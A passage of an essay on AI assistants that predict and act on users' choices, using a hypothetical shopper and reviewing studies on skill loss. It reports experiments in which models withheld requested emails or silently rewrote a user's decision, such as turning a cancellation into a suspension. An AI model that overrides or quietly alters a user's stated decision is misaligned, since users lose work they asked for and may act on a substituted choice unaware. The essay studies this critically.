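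But following the actual Ana has a drawback, because her tastes now depend partly on what she has been given and what she has missed. If they narrowed to whatever usually arrives, the assistant would become more accurate as she chose less. Each present would match what she would have chosen that year, but the whole series would differ from what she would have chosen over a lifetime of shopping.

The assistant could use its forecast less intrusively. In the second year, it might suggest the chess set, remind Ana of what her husband said, and let her choose.

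### What fades without practice

Studies of people using AI or decision software give some support to Mill's claim that judgement needs exercise, which bears on how different the two Anas would become. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) collects several. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do tasks unaided. Auditors who had worked mainly with decision software were less able to perform audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. Students who had AI prompts while reviewing each other's work wrote shorter, more generic comments once the prompts were removed.

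These findings vary in strength. The evidence from the financial professionals is self-reported. The auditors may have differed in other ways, such as the firms that hired them. The students did worse without the prompts than with them, which shows that the prompts were useful but not that the students had lost a skill. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be a loss of skill. They also accept that some losses don't matter much, since a programmer who writes worse code alone may write better code with an assistant.

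It is reasonable to conclude that people can get worse at professional judgements that software makes for them, but the idea that someone who stops choosing presents would lose track of her own taste, or her husband's, is conjecture. An auditor who stops doing audits has few other chances to practise, whereas Ana still lives with her husband and hears what he says. She might even notice more if she weren't worrying about the shopping.

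Most experiments in which people are given things last a single session, which is too short to settle this. In a direct test, one group would choose for themselves and another would receive their predicted choices for a year or more. Both groups would then choose from the same new options, and researchers would compare how well they chose and how much their tastes had changed.

### Held to an earlier self

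A real assistant may follow its old records of Ana rather than the actual Ana or the shopper. Annoni and colleagues point out that people keep changing, while a language model stays the same after training. A system that stores past conversations can take in new information, but it may also keep acting on what a user used to want.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested whether six models would follow requests that contradicted what the user had said earlier. In one scenario, a simulated executive spent ten rounds of conversation defending the decision to remove an employee called Alex, then asked the model for an email offering Alex the job back. In another, the executive came to regret the decision, then asked for an announcement that ruled out Alex's return. The models failed to provide the requested text in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided it in only 4 of its 45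 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. The five models tested without the earlier conversation complied with the same requests all 130 times, so the history caused the failures.

Some models appeared to comply but changed the decision. In another scenario, a founder who had been planning to take a company public decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did this properly. In 36, the email told the board that the plan was on hold or delayed, and in the other 45 the model withheld the email.

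Yang then studied what people do with such a text. In an imaginary investment scenario, 360 participants decided to withdraw their money from a startup and asked an AI for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the AI instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 sent it. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted the suspension, but 11 said they still wanted to cancel. This group rated the AI as no more inclined to change their minds than did people whose AI had written what they asked for.

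The letter may not have persuaded all 34, because 43% of participants who received the correct letter also ended up saying they preferred suspension. The researchers had written the AI's replies in advance, no real money was at stake, and no participant had spent months with an assistant that remembered them. The experiment is good evidence that people can act on a substituted decision without objecting, but it doesn't show how often real assistants cause this.

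Ana would find it harder than those participants to notice the AI's mistakes. They had told the AI what they wanted, so a careful reader could see that the letter was wrong. In Substituted, Ana gives no instruction that could conflict with an old profile. If she has stopped liking blue since the spring and hasn't told anyone, the assistant may keep buying blue things, and she may find reasons to like them.

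As a safeguard, the assistant could leave some purchases to Ana, perhaps one in ten, and record its forecasts beforehand without showing them to her. Its makers could then compare the forecasts with Ana's current choices, and she would get some practice at choosing. The sample would have to include presents as well as groceries, because an assistant that predicts routine purchases well may still be bad at predicting which presents she would choose.
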